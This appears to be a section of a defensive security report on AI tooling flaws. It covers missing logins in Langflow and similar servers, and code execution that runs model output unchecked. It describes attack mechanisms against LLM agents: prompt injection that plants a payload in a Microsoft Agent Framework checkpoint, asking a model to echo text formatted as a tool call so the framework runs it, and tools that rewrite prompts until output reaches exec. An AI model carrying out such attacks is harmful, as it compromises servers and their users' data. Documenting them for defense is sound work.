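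According to the security company Rapid7, Langflow's developers fixed the flaw by adding authentication. This removed the cause VulnCheck had listed but not the one NVD had listed. A year later, Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026) described the same checker, which still passed code to `exec` without a sandbox in versions up to 1.10.0. Any logged-in user could run commands with the server's full permissions.

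This gives the only user of a Langflow server nothing they didn't already have, but on a shared server, anyone with the least privileged account can read everyone else's stored keys and data.

### Flows that are public on purpose

Langflow also lets users share a flow through a link, so that people can use it without an account. The server should run the version of the flow that its owner saved. Rapid7 explains that in releases before 1.9.0, a visitor could supply a different version containing their own Python, and the server would run that instead (CVE-2026-33017).

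Requiring a login would remove this flaw but defeat the purpose of the link. It is better to let anonymous visitors use the saved flow without letting them change its code. Averlon's *CVE-2026-48519* describes visitors supplying code through the same feature in versions before 1.9.2, so the problem persisted after version 1.9.0.

The problem appeared again in another Langflow feature in August 2026. Security NEXT reports that Langflow's public interface for communication between agents didn't properly enforce its limits on running code. A stranger could exploit this if the operator had turned the interface on and published an agent that required no login (CVE-2026-19286).

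### Automatic login

Langflow has a setting called `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN` that signs every visitor in as a superuser, an account with full administrative rights, without asking for a password. It was on by default through version 1.12.8.

IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) reports that in Langflow versions up to 1.10.0, any caller who could reach the login function received a superuser token that lasted 365 days. Langflow's rules about requests from other websites were also so loose that a malicious page might have been able to steal a token through a visitor's browser. IBM classified the flaw as CWE-306 and scored it 9.8 (CVE-2026-9103).

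Since 2025 the code checker had accepted only logged-in callers, but another function gave a login token to anyone who asked, so a stranger could still use the checker. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) treats this combination as a separate vulnerability, CVE-2026-9198. Version 1.10.1 fixed it in July 2026.

The scores don't show how much the combination matters. The checker alone scores 9.9 even though an attacker needs an account to exploit it, while the combination requires no account and scores 9.8. The checker scores higher because the analysts assumed that damage from it could spread beyond Langflow, but didn't assume this for the combination. An operator who ranked the two flaws by score would prioritize the one that is harder to exploit.

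### What "account needed" is worth

According to their records, many of Langflow's other flaws can be exploited only by someone with an account, which typically lowers their severity scores from 9.8 to 8.8. Automatic login effectively removes that requirement wherever a stranger can obtain the login.

IBM says so itself in two cases. One is the combination with the code checker. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* covers the other, which involves a component that runs Python with limited access to other modules. Code could get around those limits because Python's built-in functions were still available. IBM concludes that this weakness, together with automatic login, let strangers run commands on the server (CVE-2026-10561).

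This reasoning likely applies to Langflow's other "account needed" flaws in versions up to 1.10.0, where IBM confirms that any caller could get a superuser token. The inference is weaker for later versions because the fix in 1.10.1 may have stopped some callers from getting one.

Strangers could also get past the account requirement in other ways:

- Langflow let strangers register accounts, according to IBM's *Unauthenticated User Registration Could Lead to Remote Code Execution*. If the operator had set new accounts to become active immediately, a stranger could log in and run code.
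- A flaw in downloading profile pictures let strangers read other files on servers older than 1.7.1, including the secret key that signs login tokens. Anyone with that key can probably make their own token, so CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) advises operators to replace the key after upgrading.
- With one MCP feature turned on, Langflow treated callers without credentials as the superuser. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* attributes this to an incomplete earlier fix.

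A record may also be wrong about whether an attacker needs an account. IBM's August 2026 bulletin, *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation*, describes CVE-2026-8182 as letting anyone on the internet run code without credentials. But the bulletin's score of 8.8 for the flaw assumes the attacker has an account. The description and the score can't both be right, so operators should plan for an attacker who doesn't need one.

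Langflow's developers had also tried to restrict what account holders could run. One setting reserves custom components for administrators. According to IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to remote code execution due to authorization policy bypass*, the function for saving components enforced this rule, but the function for building flows accepted the same code without checking it. Another optional setting allows only trusted components, which Langflow identified by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the code. Langflow compared only part of the hash, so an attacker could write different code that matched.

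These restrictions are worth having on a shared server, but the administrator-only rule can't do much while automatic login is on. Langflow then signs visitors in as superusers, who are administrators, so the rule would let them through even if it were perfectly enforced.

### Langflow flaws that attackers have used

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. The catalogue listed six Langflow flaws on 30 October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

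CISA added the original code checker flaw to its catalogue on 5 May 2025, four weeks after the flaw was published, under the name "Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability". In May 2026 it added CVE-2025-34291, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a failure to check where a request came from that could allow complete takeover of the system. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that CISA added CVE-2026-9198, the automatic login combination, in August, about a month after IBM disclosed it. CVE-2026-0770, another flaw in the code checker, is probably also in the catalogue, since Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* is tagged with the catalogue's name.

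Attackers can be exploiting a flaw that isn't in the catalogue. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 1 September that attackers were using CVE-2026-0768 to run code without an account. CrowdSec recorded attempts to exploit the profile picture flaw from 275 addresses in the second half of August. At the end of October, CISA's newest Langflow entry was still the one from August, so it had apparently added neither flaw in response.

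Attackers also still try old flaws. A social media post that Intruder collected in November 2026 reports an attempt to steal AI service keys from a decoy server through the original code checker flaw, more than a year and a half after that flaw was published.

### An assistant that writes components

In all these attacks, the caller supplies the code or gets it onto the server some other way. Langflow also has an Agentic Assistant, which uses a model to write components for the user. This feature introduced the second fault, because Langflow ran the model's output without checks.

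According to IBM's August bulletin, Langflow ran a component's model-written Python on the server while validating it, before the user had approved anything (CVE-2026-9196). The code could contact other machines or read files. This is much like the mistake in the original code checker, except that a model wrote the code. Asking the user to review and approve the component couldn't prevent the damage, because it might already have happened by then.

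Even a perfect login wouldn't remove this flaw. The attacker IBM describes already has an account, and a model could also write damaging code by mistake for an honest user. If Langflow had confined the code during validation, neither could have done much harm. IBM lists version 1.11.0 as the fix.

### The October 2026 bulletin

On 28 October 2026, IBM published a bulletin with four more Langflow flaws, which affect every version from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8:

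| Flaw | Score | Account needed | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-93680 | 9.8 | No | Get around authentication |
| CVE-2026-110186 | 9.8 | No | Run code on the server |
| CVE-2026-110193 | 8.8 | Yes, with few rights | Make the Agentic Assistant produce or submit a component that runs system commands |
| CVE-2026-110192 | 6.5 | Yes | Obtain poorly protected credentials |

A perfect login would remove the authentication bypass and keep strangers from running code through CVE-2026-110186. It wouldn't remove the assistant flaw, because that attacker is already a legitimate user. Confinement would remove the assistant flaw, at least where the model writes the component. Neither remedy fits the credential flaw well, which calls for better protection of stored secrets.

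IBM gives few details about how the attacks work. It says that a stranger can run code through the function that lists Langflow's MCP tools. This must be CVE-2026-110186, the only one of the four flaws with that effect. IBM describes another flaw as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control" but doesn't explain which callers could get past that control. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, plausibly takes this flaw to be the authentication bypass.

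A public module for Metasploit, a toolkit for testing and exploiting vulnerabilities, already uses the authentication bypass. The module lists a server's MCP tools without credentials but doesn't run code. Its author tested it with automatic login turned on. The Hacker News points out that IBM doesn't say whether turning automatic login off protects a server, so operators shouldn't rely on that setting instead of upgrading. Cornelißen knew of no attacks using the new flaws as of 3 November.

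The two faults could combine most directly in the assistant flaw. Exploiting it requires an account with few rights, and automatic login gives a visitor an account with full rights. A stranger could therefore probably use the assistant to run commands on a server in its default configuration. IBM doesn't say this about CVE-2026-110193. Whether it is true depends on what the earlier fixes to automatic login blocked, and IBM's remark about an incomplete fix suggests that they didn't block everything.

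Fixing only one fault would still leave a problem. If an operator turned off automatic login, a colleague with a limited account could still misuse the assistant. If IBM fixed only the assistant, a stranger with a superuser account could still write a Python component by hand, which Langflow lets its users do.

IBM offers no workaround, but version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, fixes all four flaws and turns automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8 came out the same day and still has the flaws, so an operator who installs the newest release in the 1.12 series remains exposed.

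Under the new default, people who have never used a password may be unable to log in after upgrading unless they first prepare their account for password sign-in. Langflow's documentation warns against deleting or reinstalling the program to regain access, because this can permanently remove flows. Cornelißen also advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to replace the keys stored on it, since upgrading doesn't disable keys that someone has already copied.

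Operators should now upgrade past version 1.13.0. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), published on 3 December, describes a flaw in which the storage areas for users and flows could have overlapping names, so a logged-in user could read or change data that wasn't theirs. Version 1.13.1 separates the two areas. Exploiting this flaw also requires an account, which an attacker has to get first if automatic login is off.

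## How often are the two faults reported, and how are they found?

Langflow has had so many recorded flaws that its record can't be used to judge how common the two faults are in other AI tools. Two groups of researchers have counted vulnerabilities across many tools, but neither sorted them into exactly these two faults, so their counts need some interpretation.

### Counts from public records

For *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues started with 4,157 reports from public databases, security companies and Huntr's paid bug hunters. They removed duplicates, irrelevant reports and anything older than ChatGPT, which left 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects.

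Two researchers worked out the cause of each flaw separately, and a third settled disagreements. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two raters scored 0.65 on the first tenth of the flaws. After clarifying their definitions, they scored 0.91 on another tenth and stayed above 0.8 for the rest.

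The largest group was path traversal (121 flaws), in which an attacker gets a program to use a file outside the intended folder. Improper access control accounted for 76 flaws (14.4%), and errors in validating a model's output accounted for 24 (4.5%).

Few of the 76 access control flaws are missing logins. In 28 of them, a program assigned the wrong privileges, and in 24 it failed to check what a user was authorized to do. Another 15 let a malicious website send requests through a logged-in user's browser. The remaining nine include missing authentication (CWE-306) and other weaknesses.

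Wang and colleagues also put some access problems in other categories, so the total number of missing logins can't be worked out from their category counts. They classed 13 more access control flaws as specific to LLM workflows, including one in Lunary, a tool for monitoring models, that let a user from one organisation edit another organisation's prompts. They put a Ray flaw under distributed training, although it let anyone who could reach a port run code by sending pickled data.

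The 24 output errors are a much better match for the fault of running model output without checks. Eleven led to code or command injection, five to database injection, four to file manipulation and three to cross-site scripting. The remaining one let an attacker make the server contact an address of their choice. The flaws in LlamaIndex's table engine, LangChain's GraphCypherQAChain and the LoLLMs web interface are among the 24. Ma and colleagues found an even smaller share in their dataset, 41 of 2,888.

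These shares depend heavily on where people looked. Huntr supplied 348 of the 529 flaws, so projects that attract paid bug hunters have more reported flaws. Applications and chat interfaces averaged ten flaws per project and agent frameworks averaged 3.4, but this doesn't show that agent frameworks were safer.

Shifat and colleagues studied a narrower set of 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned terms related to language models. Code injection (CWE-94) was the most common weakness, with 24 occurrences. Command injection (CWE-77) and unsafe deserialization appeared 22 times each. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them.

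Because a keyword can match unrelated software, the researchers reviewed all 133 affected packages by hand and excluded 35 advisories. They then drew 100 at random from the remaining 260 and labelled them with the OWASP categories for LLM applications. Of these, 37 received multiple labels.

Twelve of the 100 involved improper output handling. The usual margin of error for such a sample, at 95% confidence, is:

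```
1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100) × √((260 − 100) / (260 − 1)) ≈ 0.05
```

The share among all 260 advisories is therefore probably between about 7% and 17%. Ten of the twelve were also labeled as prompt injection and eight as excessive agency, and seven had all three labels. In those seven, an attacker could influence the model, and the program didn't check the model's output and could do something harmful with it.

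The same sample contained at least six cases of missing authentication, all labelled as supply chain risks. OWASP's supply chain category mainly covers compromised models, data and dependencies, not missing logins. The annotators seem to have used it more broadly, for flaws in components that other people build on. It was their largest category, with 44 advisories, but not all of them were cases of tampering.

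Improper output handling is more common in this sample than in Wang and colleagues' dataset, at 12% against 4.5%. These figures can't establish a trend, because Shifat and colleagues allowed several labels per flaw, whereas Wang and colleagues gave each flaw one cause. Part of the increase could still be real, since developers have given models more tools.

### Old weaknesses in new places

Wang and colleagues classify 98 of the 529 vulnerabilities they studied (18.5%) as specific to LLMs. Shifat and colleagues find no evidence of new weakness classes. The two teams asked different questions, so their results are compatible.

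Wang and colleagues call a flaw LLM-specific if it arises from something characteristic of these systems, such as a model file, a prompt template or a model's output. Shifat and colleagues look instead at what mistake the programmer made. The LlamaIndex flaw, for example, is LLM-specific by Wang and colleagues' definition because the dangerous code comes from a model, but the programmer's mistake, passing untrusted text to `exec`, is an old one.

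The same is true of most of the 98. The largest subgroup, with 28 flaws, is unsafe deserialization while loading a model file. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that another 16, in tools for managing models, come from traditional attacks, but count them as LLM-specific because the attacks now affect LLM workflows.

Shifat and colleagues' method also makes a new class of flaw hard to find, because it relies on the CWE labels in advisories, and advisory writers must choose those labels from an existing catalogue. The absence of new labels is good evidence that familiar coding mistakes are still common, but weaker evidence that nothing about these flaws is new.

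### Known flaws on running servers

Wang and colleagues also estimated how many servers run software with a known flaw. They selected 233 remotely exploitable vulnerabilities in 21 projects and searched for installations with FOFA, the search engine used for the April 2025 census. FOFA listed 353,211 services, of which 63,243 replied. They compared each service's version number with the versions named in advisories. By this test, 28,870 services, or 45.6% of those that replied, had at least one of the flaws.

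The results for five of the projects are below. Dify is a platform for building AI applications, and RAGFlow answers questions using a collection of documents.

| Tool | Found | Replied | Affected version | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 100,706 | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68.3% |
| Open WebUI | 67,490 | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76.2% |
| Dify | 41,438 | 16,077 | 8,809 | 54.8% |
| Gradio | 26,610 | 5,150 | 454 | 8.8% |
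| RAGFlow | 4,791 | 1,535 | 1,288 | 83.9% |

Open WebUI had a high share of affected versions even though almost every installation in the 2025 census required a login.

A version number doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit a server, though. The flaw may require an account or a feature that the operator has turned off. Wang and colleagues didn't try to exploit anything, and they acknowledge that matching by version can flag safe services and miss vulnerable ones. The 45.6% figure is best understood as the share of services that needed an update.

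Ollama's low reply rate is also puzzling. Only 8% of the addresses listed for Ollama replied in this study, compared with about 80% of the sampled Ollama servers in the census, which used the same search engine. Old entries in the index could explain part of the gap, but Wang and colleagues don't discuss it.

### Flaws without a public record

Vulnerability databases undercount both faults. A missing login often comes from a setting or a deliberate default, and a developer who considers the behaviour intended has little reason to request a CVE. An operator's mistake with a sound tool doesn't qualify for a CVE. Flaws in programs that a company writes for itself, such as the job runner and the table assistant, normally don't reach a public database either.

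When a tool runs model output without checks, the flaw often does get a vulnerability record, but the record may not mention the model. Shifat and colleagues had to search by keyword, and they acknowledge that they may therefore have missed advisories that don't use the usual terms.

Several flaws found by the security company Check Point have no CVE. On 5 August 2026, its researchers Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal presented 11 flaws in six agent frameworks at the Black Hat security conference. Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, lists the frameworks as LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit.

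Google's kit included a development assistant that outsiders could use to run code without a login. The assistant's endpoint didn't appear in the list of applications, but the kit's command for deploying to Google's cloud published it along with everything else. An attacker could obtain service keys through the assistant. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026) adds that the assistant could write files, and that generated Python ran when the program imported it. The flaw therefore seems to combine both faults. Callahan reports that Google at first refused to call it a bug, then made a partial fix and paid the researchers $3,133.70. Google issued no CVE.

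In Microsoft Agent Framework, one user could use prompt injection to get harmful data into a checkpoint, a saved copy of an agent's state. When another user rewound the session to that point, the framework unpacked the data and ran the attacker's code on the server. Microsoft fixed the flaw and paid $10,000 but issued no CVE, because the framework wasn't yet generally available. The limited release suggests that few businesses were exposed, but anyone who had installed the early version had no identifier to search for.

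In Nexus Podcast's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal says the research produced 21 findings and 12 CVEs. The figure of 11 flaws covers only one conference talk, and the researchers gave another about Cloudflare's software for running code written by agents. Since at least two of the 11 flaws have no CVE, at least three of the 12 CVEs must belong to other findings.

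Cloudflare issued none of those identifiers. According to Tal, the company confirmed two critical flaws and paid for the reports, but said its policy for the project was not to issue CVEs or advisories. People can download the affected program and run it themselves, and someone who had kept a version from January 2026 would have had no notice of its critical flaws, which were all fixed by a release in June.

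Many of Check Point's findings fit neither fault neatly. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes an attack on LangGraph, a framework for agents that keep a memory of earlier steps. An attacker could alter a database query so that the result contained an invented record, and LangGraph would unpack the record and run code from it. This worked only if an application let callers filter an agent's history and stored that history with LangGraph's SQLite component. The attacker didn't have to manipulate a model, and a legitimate user could have carried out the attack even if the application required a login and confined model output.

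The LangChain flaw is closer to running model output without checks. Tal explains that the researchers asked an agent to call a tool with harmless-looking parameters. LangChain saved the call, and when it later loaded the agent's memory, the saved data could make it create a Python object of the attacker's choice. The unsafe step was in the code that rebuilt the memory, so the attack worked whatever tools the developer had attached.

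### When nobody has looked

A project may have no CVEs because nobody has reviewed its security. In late 2024 and early 2025, Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, examined 25 popular AI projects, including Ollama, LangChain, LlamaIndex, Flowise and Ray. They did this for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges audits of open-source software.

Twelve of the projects had no CVEs from the previous two years, and the auditors found no sign of earlier security work on any of them. Sixteen had no security policy, so someone who discovered a flaw had no instructions for reporting it privately. Nineteen didn't scan for security flaws with static analysis, which examines code without running it. Only one project ran such a scan on every change.

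The auditors then spent four hours reading each project's code, 100 hours in all, and found 10 vulnerabilities specific to AI. That is a high yield for such a short review, but it isn't a count of programs that execute model output, since the examples they describe mostly concern what goes into a model. In one, an application combined messages from several people into a single prompt without removing the markers that separate them, so a user could write a message that the model would treat as one of the developer's instructions.

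In another example, an attacker who controlled one of a user's documents could make the model give harmful health advice or ignore the other documents. The auditors couldn't point to a faulty line of code. They found the problem by considering who might supply the files, which a program that searches for dangerous function calls does not do.

They also added fuzzing to one project written in a language that doesn't protect memory automatically. Fuzzing means running a program with large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Fuzzing has since found nearly 50 bugs in that project, at least 10 of them relevant to security.

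AI models can now find and repair many flaws quickly, and Tal expects this to help. But someone has to set up the process and review its results, and he had seen this done in almost none of the projects Check Point audited. He thinks most important projects will need one to three years to adopt the process.

### Tracing backwards from a dangerous function

A search for code that runs model output without checks can start at the sink, the point where the output is executed. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, by Liu, Deng and colleagues, describes LLMSmith, an early tool that takes this approach. The team, led by Tong Liu, who found the flaw in Vanna's charting feature, presented the tool at a security conference in October 2024.

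LLMSmith begins with functions that run code, such as `exec` and `eval`. It searches the project's files for the function's name and analyses only the files that contain it, to find out which other functions call it. It then repeats the search for each of those callers, until it reaches a function that application developers are meant to use. For LangChain, one such chain, slightly shortened, was:

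```
create_csv_agent → create_pandas_dataframe_agent → PythonAstREPLTool._run → exec
```

A developer who creates an agent to answer questions about a spreadsheet sees only the name on the left. The chain shows that a question to this agent could end in a call to `exec`.

LLMSmith saves a lot of time by working backwards. It went through 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds and found 51 call chains. PyCG, an existing tool that tries to map all the calls in a program, produced nothing for LangChain or LlamaIndex in more than 24 hours.

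The researchers checked the 51 chains by hand and could use 44 of them to run arbitrary code. The other seven were false alarms, a rate of 13.7%. Only one of the 51 chains (2%) was itself wrong, because some functions had the same name. In other cases the chain was real, but an attacker couldn't control what reached the dangerous function, or the framework had a safeguard. Auto-GPT, for example, ran generated code in a Docker container.

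LLMSmith also missed two of the eight indirect calls in these chains, where Python code calls a function through related classes. It doesn't track which data moves along a chain, so a person has to decide whether a model's output can reach the end.

Liu and colleagues used the chains to identify 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed remote code execution. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVEs. Most of the chains were short, averaging two to six functions depending on the framework, so the flaws were not especially hard to find once someone looked.

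A flaw in a framework matters only if applications use the affected function, so the researchers tested 51 applications that seemed likely to do so (the match with the number of chains is a coincidence). Because a model may claim to have run code and invent a plausible result, they asked each application for results that a model of the time could hardly produce without running code, such as a cryptographic hash of a random string. Their attacks succeeded on 17 applications, of which 16 allowed remote code execution and one allowed database injection.

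The one-third rate can't be generalized to all AI applications, because the researchers picked ones they expected to be vulnerable. The remaining 34 weren't necessarily safe. A different prompt might have worked on some of them, and others may never have used an affected framework.

### From tracing to testing

Taint analysis automates what LLMSmith left to manual review. The analyst marks data from an untrusted source as tainted, and the tool follows it through the program and warns if it reaches a sink without a suitable check. For the table assistant, the analyst would mark the model's reply as tainted, and the tool would find that it goes straight to `exec`. TaintP2X (2026) applies this method to applications built on language models. It looks for "prompt-to-anything" injection, so named because a manipulated prompt can lead to many kinds of sink.

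A taint alarm shows that a path exists in the code, but not that anyone can get a model to send harmful text along it. Directed fuzzing tests this by running the program and steering the inputs toward a chosen sink. AgentFuzz, which a different research group presented at USENIX Security in 2025, applies the idea to agents. Its inputs are prompts, and it tries to get the agent's own model to produce a call that reaches the sink.

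*VIPER-MCP* combines the two approaches for MCP servers. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, explain that it finds possible paths with CodeQL, a code analysis tool, and then has a model rewrite prompts until the attacker's value reaches the sink. A success is strong evidence of a vulnerability because it demonstrates the whole route, but a failure is much weaker evidence of safety because a different prompt or model might have worked.

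### Testing the tools without a model

Ananto and colleagues attack tools without having to persuade a model. Like Microsoft, they argue that a tool should treat every argument it receives as hostile. In one demonstration, they asked a model to repeat text written in the format of a tool call. The surrounding software mistook the repeated text for a real call and ran it. This worked in six agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and resembles the formatting request Reiner used against LoLLMs in 2024.

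The program ToFu sends difficult arguments directly to the tools of an MCP server. It has to detect failures that don't cause a crash. For example, if a tool is supposed to read files in one folder and an argument makes it read a password file elsewhere, the tool may return the contents normally. An ordinary fuzzer would record this as a successful run.

ToFu therefore uses the descriptions that MCP servers provide so that models can choose between tools. If a description says that an argument is a path within a workspace, ToFu infers that the tool should refuse paths outside it. A model helps to match descriptions to a collection of 74 security checks and to write the first test inputs, but it isn't used to judge the results. Where possible, ToFu monitors which files, programs and network addresses the tool uses. Otherwise, it can only check whether the tool accepts an argument it should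 have rejected.

In October 2026 the researchers reported results for 273 open-source MCP servers with 3,405 tools. They verified 253 bugs, which affected 118 of the servers (43%) and 343 of the tools (10%). Some bugs allowed access to files outside the permitted folder, bypassed restrictions on commands, or leaked data. Others were less serious, such as those that allowed misleading entries to be inserted in a log.

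A verified bug here means that a tool did something its description implied it wouldn't do. It doesn't mean that someone demonstrated an attack through a real agent, which the researchers treat as a separate question. Because ToFu compares a tool's behavior with its description, it would have little to report if a tool described as running any shell command ran a harmful one, although that tool could be more dangerous than many that failed.

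### Looking for a missing login

None of these methods is well suited to finding a missing login. They look for a path from untrusted data to a sink, and a missing login is the absence of a check. A tracing tool that found the call to `exec` in the job runner would report the same path even if the program had a perfect login.

It is simpler to list every route, meaning each combination of an address and a request type that the program accepts, and try each one without credentials. Flask can do this inside a test, without opening a network connection:

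```python
PUBLIC = {"/static/<path:filename>"}
client = app.test_client()

for route in app.url_map.iter_rules():
    for method in route.methods - {"HEAD", "OPTIONS"}:
        reply = client.open(route.rule, method=method)
        if reply.status_code not in (401, 403) and route.rule not in PUBLIC:
            print("Answers without a login:", method, route.rule)
```

Web servers usually refuse a caller with the code 401 or 403. `PUBLIC` lists the routes the developer wants to leave open, here only the one Flask creates for files such as images. The table assistant passes because it rejects the request with a 401. The job runner fails because it doesn't refuse the caller and only returns an error because the request contains no code to run.

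This test needs no model and takes seconds, but a person has to write the list of public routes, because no program can work out whether, for example, the developer of a shared Langflow flow meant strangers to use it. The test can raise false alarms, for instance if a route checks a request's format before checking the login. Routes with a variable part, such as a user ID, need a realistic value. An unprotected route may carry out the request, so the developer should run the test on a copy with no valuable data.

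Testing a list of web routes for missing logins would miss several of the flaws described earlier. LMCache accepted messages on a ZeroMQ socket, which isn't a web route and so wouldn't be on the list. Langflow's code checker would have passed the test after 2025, even though automatic login gave strangers a token for it. A tester also has to check what a stranger could obtain from each open route.

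The list also has to be complete. The endpoint in Google's Agent Development Kit didn't appear in the list of applications, so a test that started from that list would have skipped it. A list taken from the running program's routing table is safer than one taken from documentation. It should come from the version that operators deploy, because a Docker image or a deployment command may turn on functions that the developer never sees on a laptop.

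## What stops strangers from using a tool's functions?

The job runner fails the route test because it runs code for any caller. Suppose the company wants to keep it, but only for its own engineers. A request passes through several points before it reaches `exec`, and a check at each point can block a different kind of caller.

### Other machines

The quickest repair is to change the bind address:

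```python
app.run(host="127.0.0.1")
```

When a tool is set to accept connections only from its own machine, other computers can't connect to it. Programs and other user accounts on that machine still can, and so can a hostile web page that uses DNS rebinding in an engineer's browser. The setting is also easy to undo. Hou and colleagues report that about 41% of the ComfyUI installations that revealed their system details were listening on all addresses without a login.

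Engineers on other machines will need access to the job runner. The operator can leave it on loopback and put an authenticating proxy in front of it. The proxy is a separate program that checks each caller's login and forwards approved requests. A firewall, which filters connections by address and port, can then block connections to the proxy from outside the company network. An authenticating proxy suits tools such as Ollama that have no login of their own, but callers can bypass it if someone also publishes the tool's own port. The firewall rule would still admit an attacker who had infected an office laptop.

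Some people rely on a home router instead of a firewall rule. Under IPv4, the older addressing system, the devices in a home usually share one public address, and the router drops incoming connections that no device inside requested. IPv6 has enough addresses to give each device its own, so outsiders may be able to reach a device directly. Xie and colleagues found that 2.5% of the IPv6 devices in their scan exposed at least one of the services they looked for. They examined AI tools separately, so this figure is weak evidence about those tools, but it is a reason to set the firewall rule explicitly.

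### Hostile web pages

An ordinary malicious page can't use the job runner, even from an engineer's own browser. Before a page sends JSON to another site, the browser checks whether that site allows it, and Flask doesn't by default. DNS rebinding gets around this because the browser treats the page and the job runner as one site and skips the check.

Two headers can reveal the trick. One is Origin, which AutoGen Studio also checked. The other is Host, which contains the name the browser thinks it is visiting, and after rebinding that is still the attacker's name. The job runner can check both before it handles any request:

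```python
HOSTS = {"127.0.0.1:5000", "localhost:5000"}
ORIGINS = {"http://" + host for host in HOSTS}

@app.before_request
def check_source():
    origin = request.headers.get("Origin")
    if request.host not in HOSTS or (origin and origin not in ORIGINS):
        abort(403)
```

Flask runs a `before_request` function ahead of every route. If a proxy forwards requests under another name, the operator has to add that name to the list.

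These checks block only attacks made through a browser. Any other program can set both headers itself, so another user of the same machine could still run code. A server on loopback still needs the checks. mcp-go, a library for building MCP servers, didn't check the Host header before version 0.56.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026). A web page could therefore call the tools of a server whose developer had assumed only local software could connect.

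### A token from the first start

The next repair is a secret that the job runner generates each time it starts:

```python
TOKEN = secrets.token_urlsafe(32)
print("Token for this session:", TOKEN)

@app.before_request
def check_token():
    sent = request.headers.get("Authorization", "")
    if not secrets.compare_digest(sent, "Bearer " + TOKEN):
        abort(401)
```

Requiring the token shuts out people and programs on the same machine that don't have it. It also still works if someone later changes the bind address, which makes it the most valuable of the repairs described so far. Nobody has to invent a password, and there is no period after installation when the tool is open.

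The token has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so an attacker won't guess it but might steal it, for example by reading it in transit. In the April 2025 census, Hou and colleagues found 129,811 services, about 40% of the total, reachable over plain HTTP, which doesn't encrypt requests. If callers are on other machines, the operator needs HTTPS as well as a token.

### The MCP Inspector fix

MCP Inspector needed much the same repairs in 2025. Developers use this official tool, which consists of a web page and a proxy program, to test MCP servers. The proxy can start stdio servers, and before version 0.14.1 it accepted the command to start one from any caller. Tenable, whose researcher Rémy Marot is credited with the discovery, found that an attacker could take over a developer's computer if the developer simply visited a malicious website. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a severity score of 9.4, and NIST's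 record classifies it as missing authentication (CWE-306).

Anthropic, which maintained the tool, learned of the problem on 26 March 2025 and got a second report on 18 April, according to Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) dates the public advisory to 13 June. The code change that MCP Inspector published made four changes to the proxy's defaults:

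- It generates a random token at start-up and requires it with every request.
- It listens only on 127.0.0.1.
- It accepts browser requests only from the Inspector's own page, which it recognises by the Origin header.
- To turn the token off, a developer has to set an option called `DANGEROUSLY_OMIT_AUTH`.

Lumelsky compares the token with Jupyter's and thinks the Origin check completely closed the route through the browser. According to the tool's current documentation, an Origin check isn't enough by itself. The Inspector now writes the token into its start page so that bookmarks keep working. After DNS rebinding, a hostile page could request that start page as part of its own site, and browsers send no Origin header with such a request. A Host check that runs before every route stops the hostile page from loading the start page and reading the token, according to the Model Context Protocol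 documentation.

Anyone who can load the start page can probably get the token from it. If the Inspector listens on a network address, the token may therefore do little to stop someone on the same network, and the operator should add a firewall rule or an authenticating proxy.

An unknown number of old copies remain in use. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* counted 560 installations visible through the search engine Shodan but could not determine which versions they ran.

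### What each caller may do

The job runner now refuses strangers, but everyone with the token can do everything. Suppose the company adds a page where managers can see which jobs are running. They have no reason to start any. The operator can give each person a separate token and replace the single-token check with one that also looks up the person's role:

```python
ROLES = load_roles()      # each person's token and role
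ALLOWED = {
    "run":       {"engineer"},
    "list_jobs": {"engineer", "manager"},
}

@app.before_request
def check_permission():
    role = ROLES.get(token_from(request))
    if role is None:
        abort(401)
    if role not in ALLOWED.get(request.endpoint, set()):
        abort(403)
```

`load_roles` and `token_from` stand for routine code, and `request.endpoint` is the name of the function the request would call. A manager who tries to run code is refused.

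The last line also refuses requests by default. If a developer adds a function and forgets to list it in `ALLOWED`, nobody can use it, so someone will soon notice the mistake. If each function has its own check instead, forgetting one leaves that function open without anyone noticing. AutoGen Studio's MCP connection was open for this reason. The default applies only to requests that reach this line, so a second channel such as LMCache's ZeroMQ socket would need its own check.

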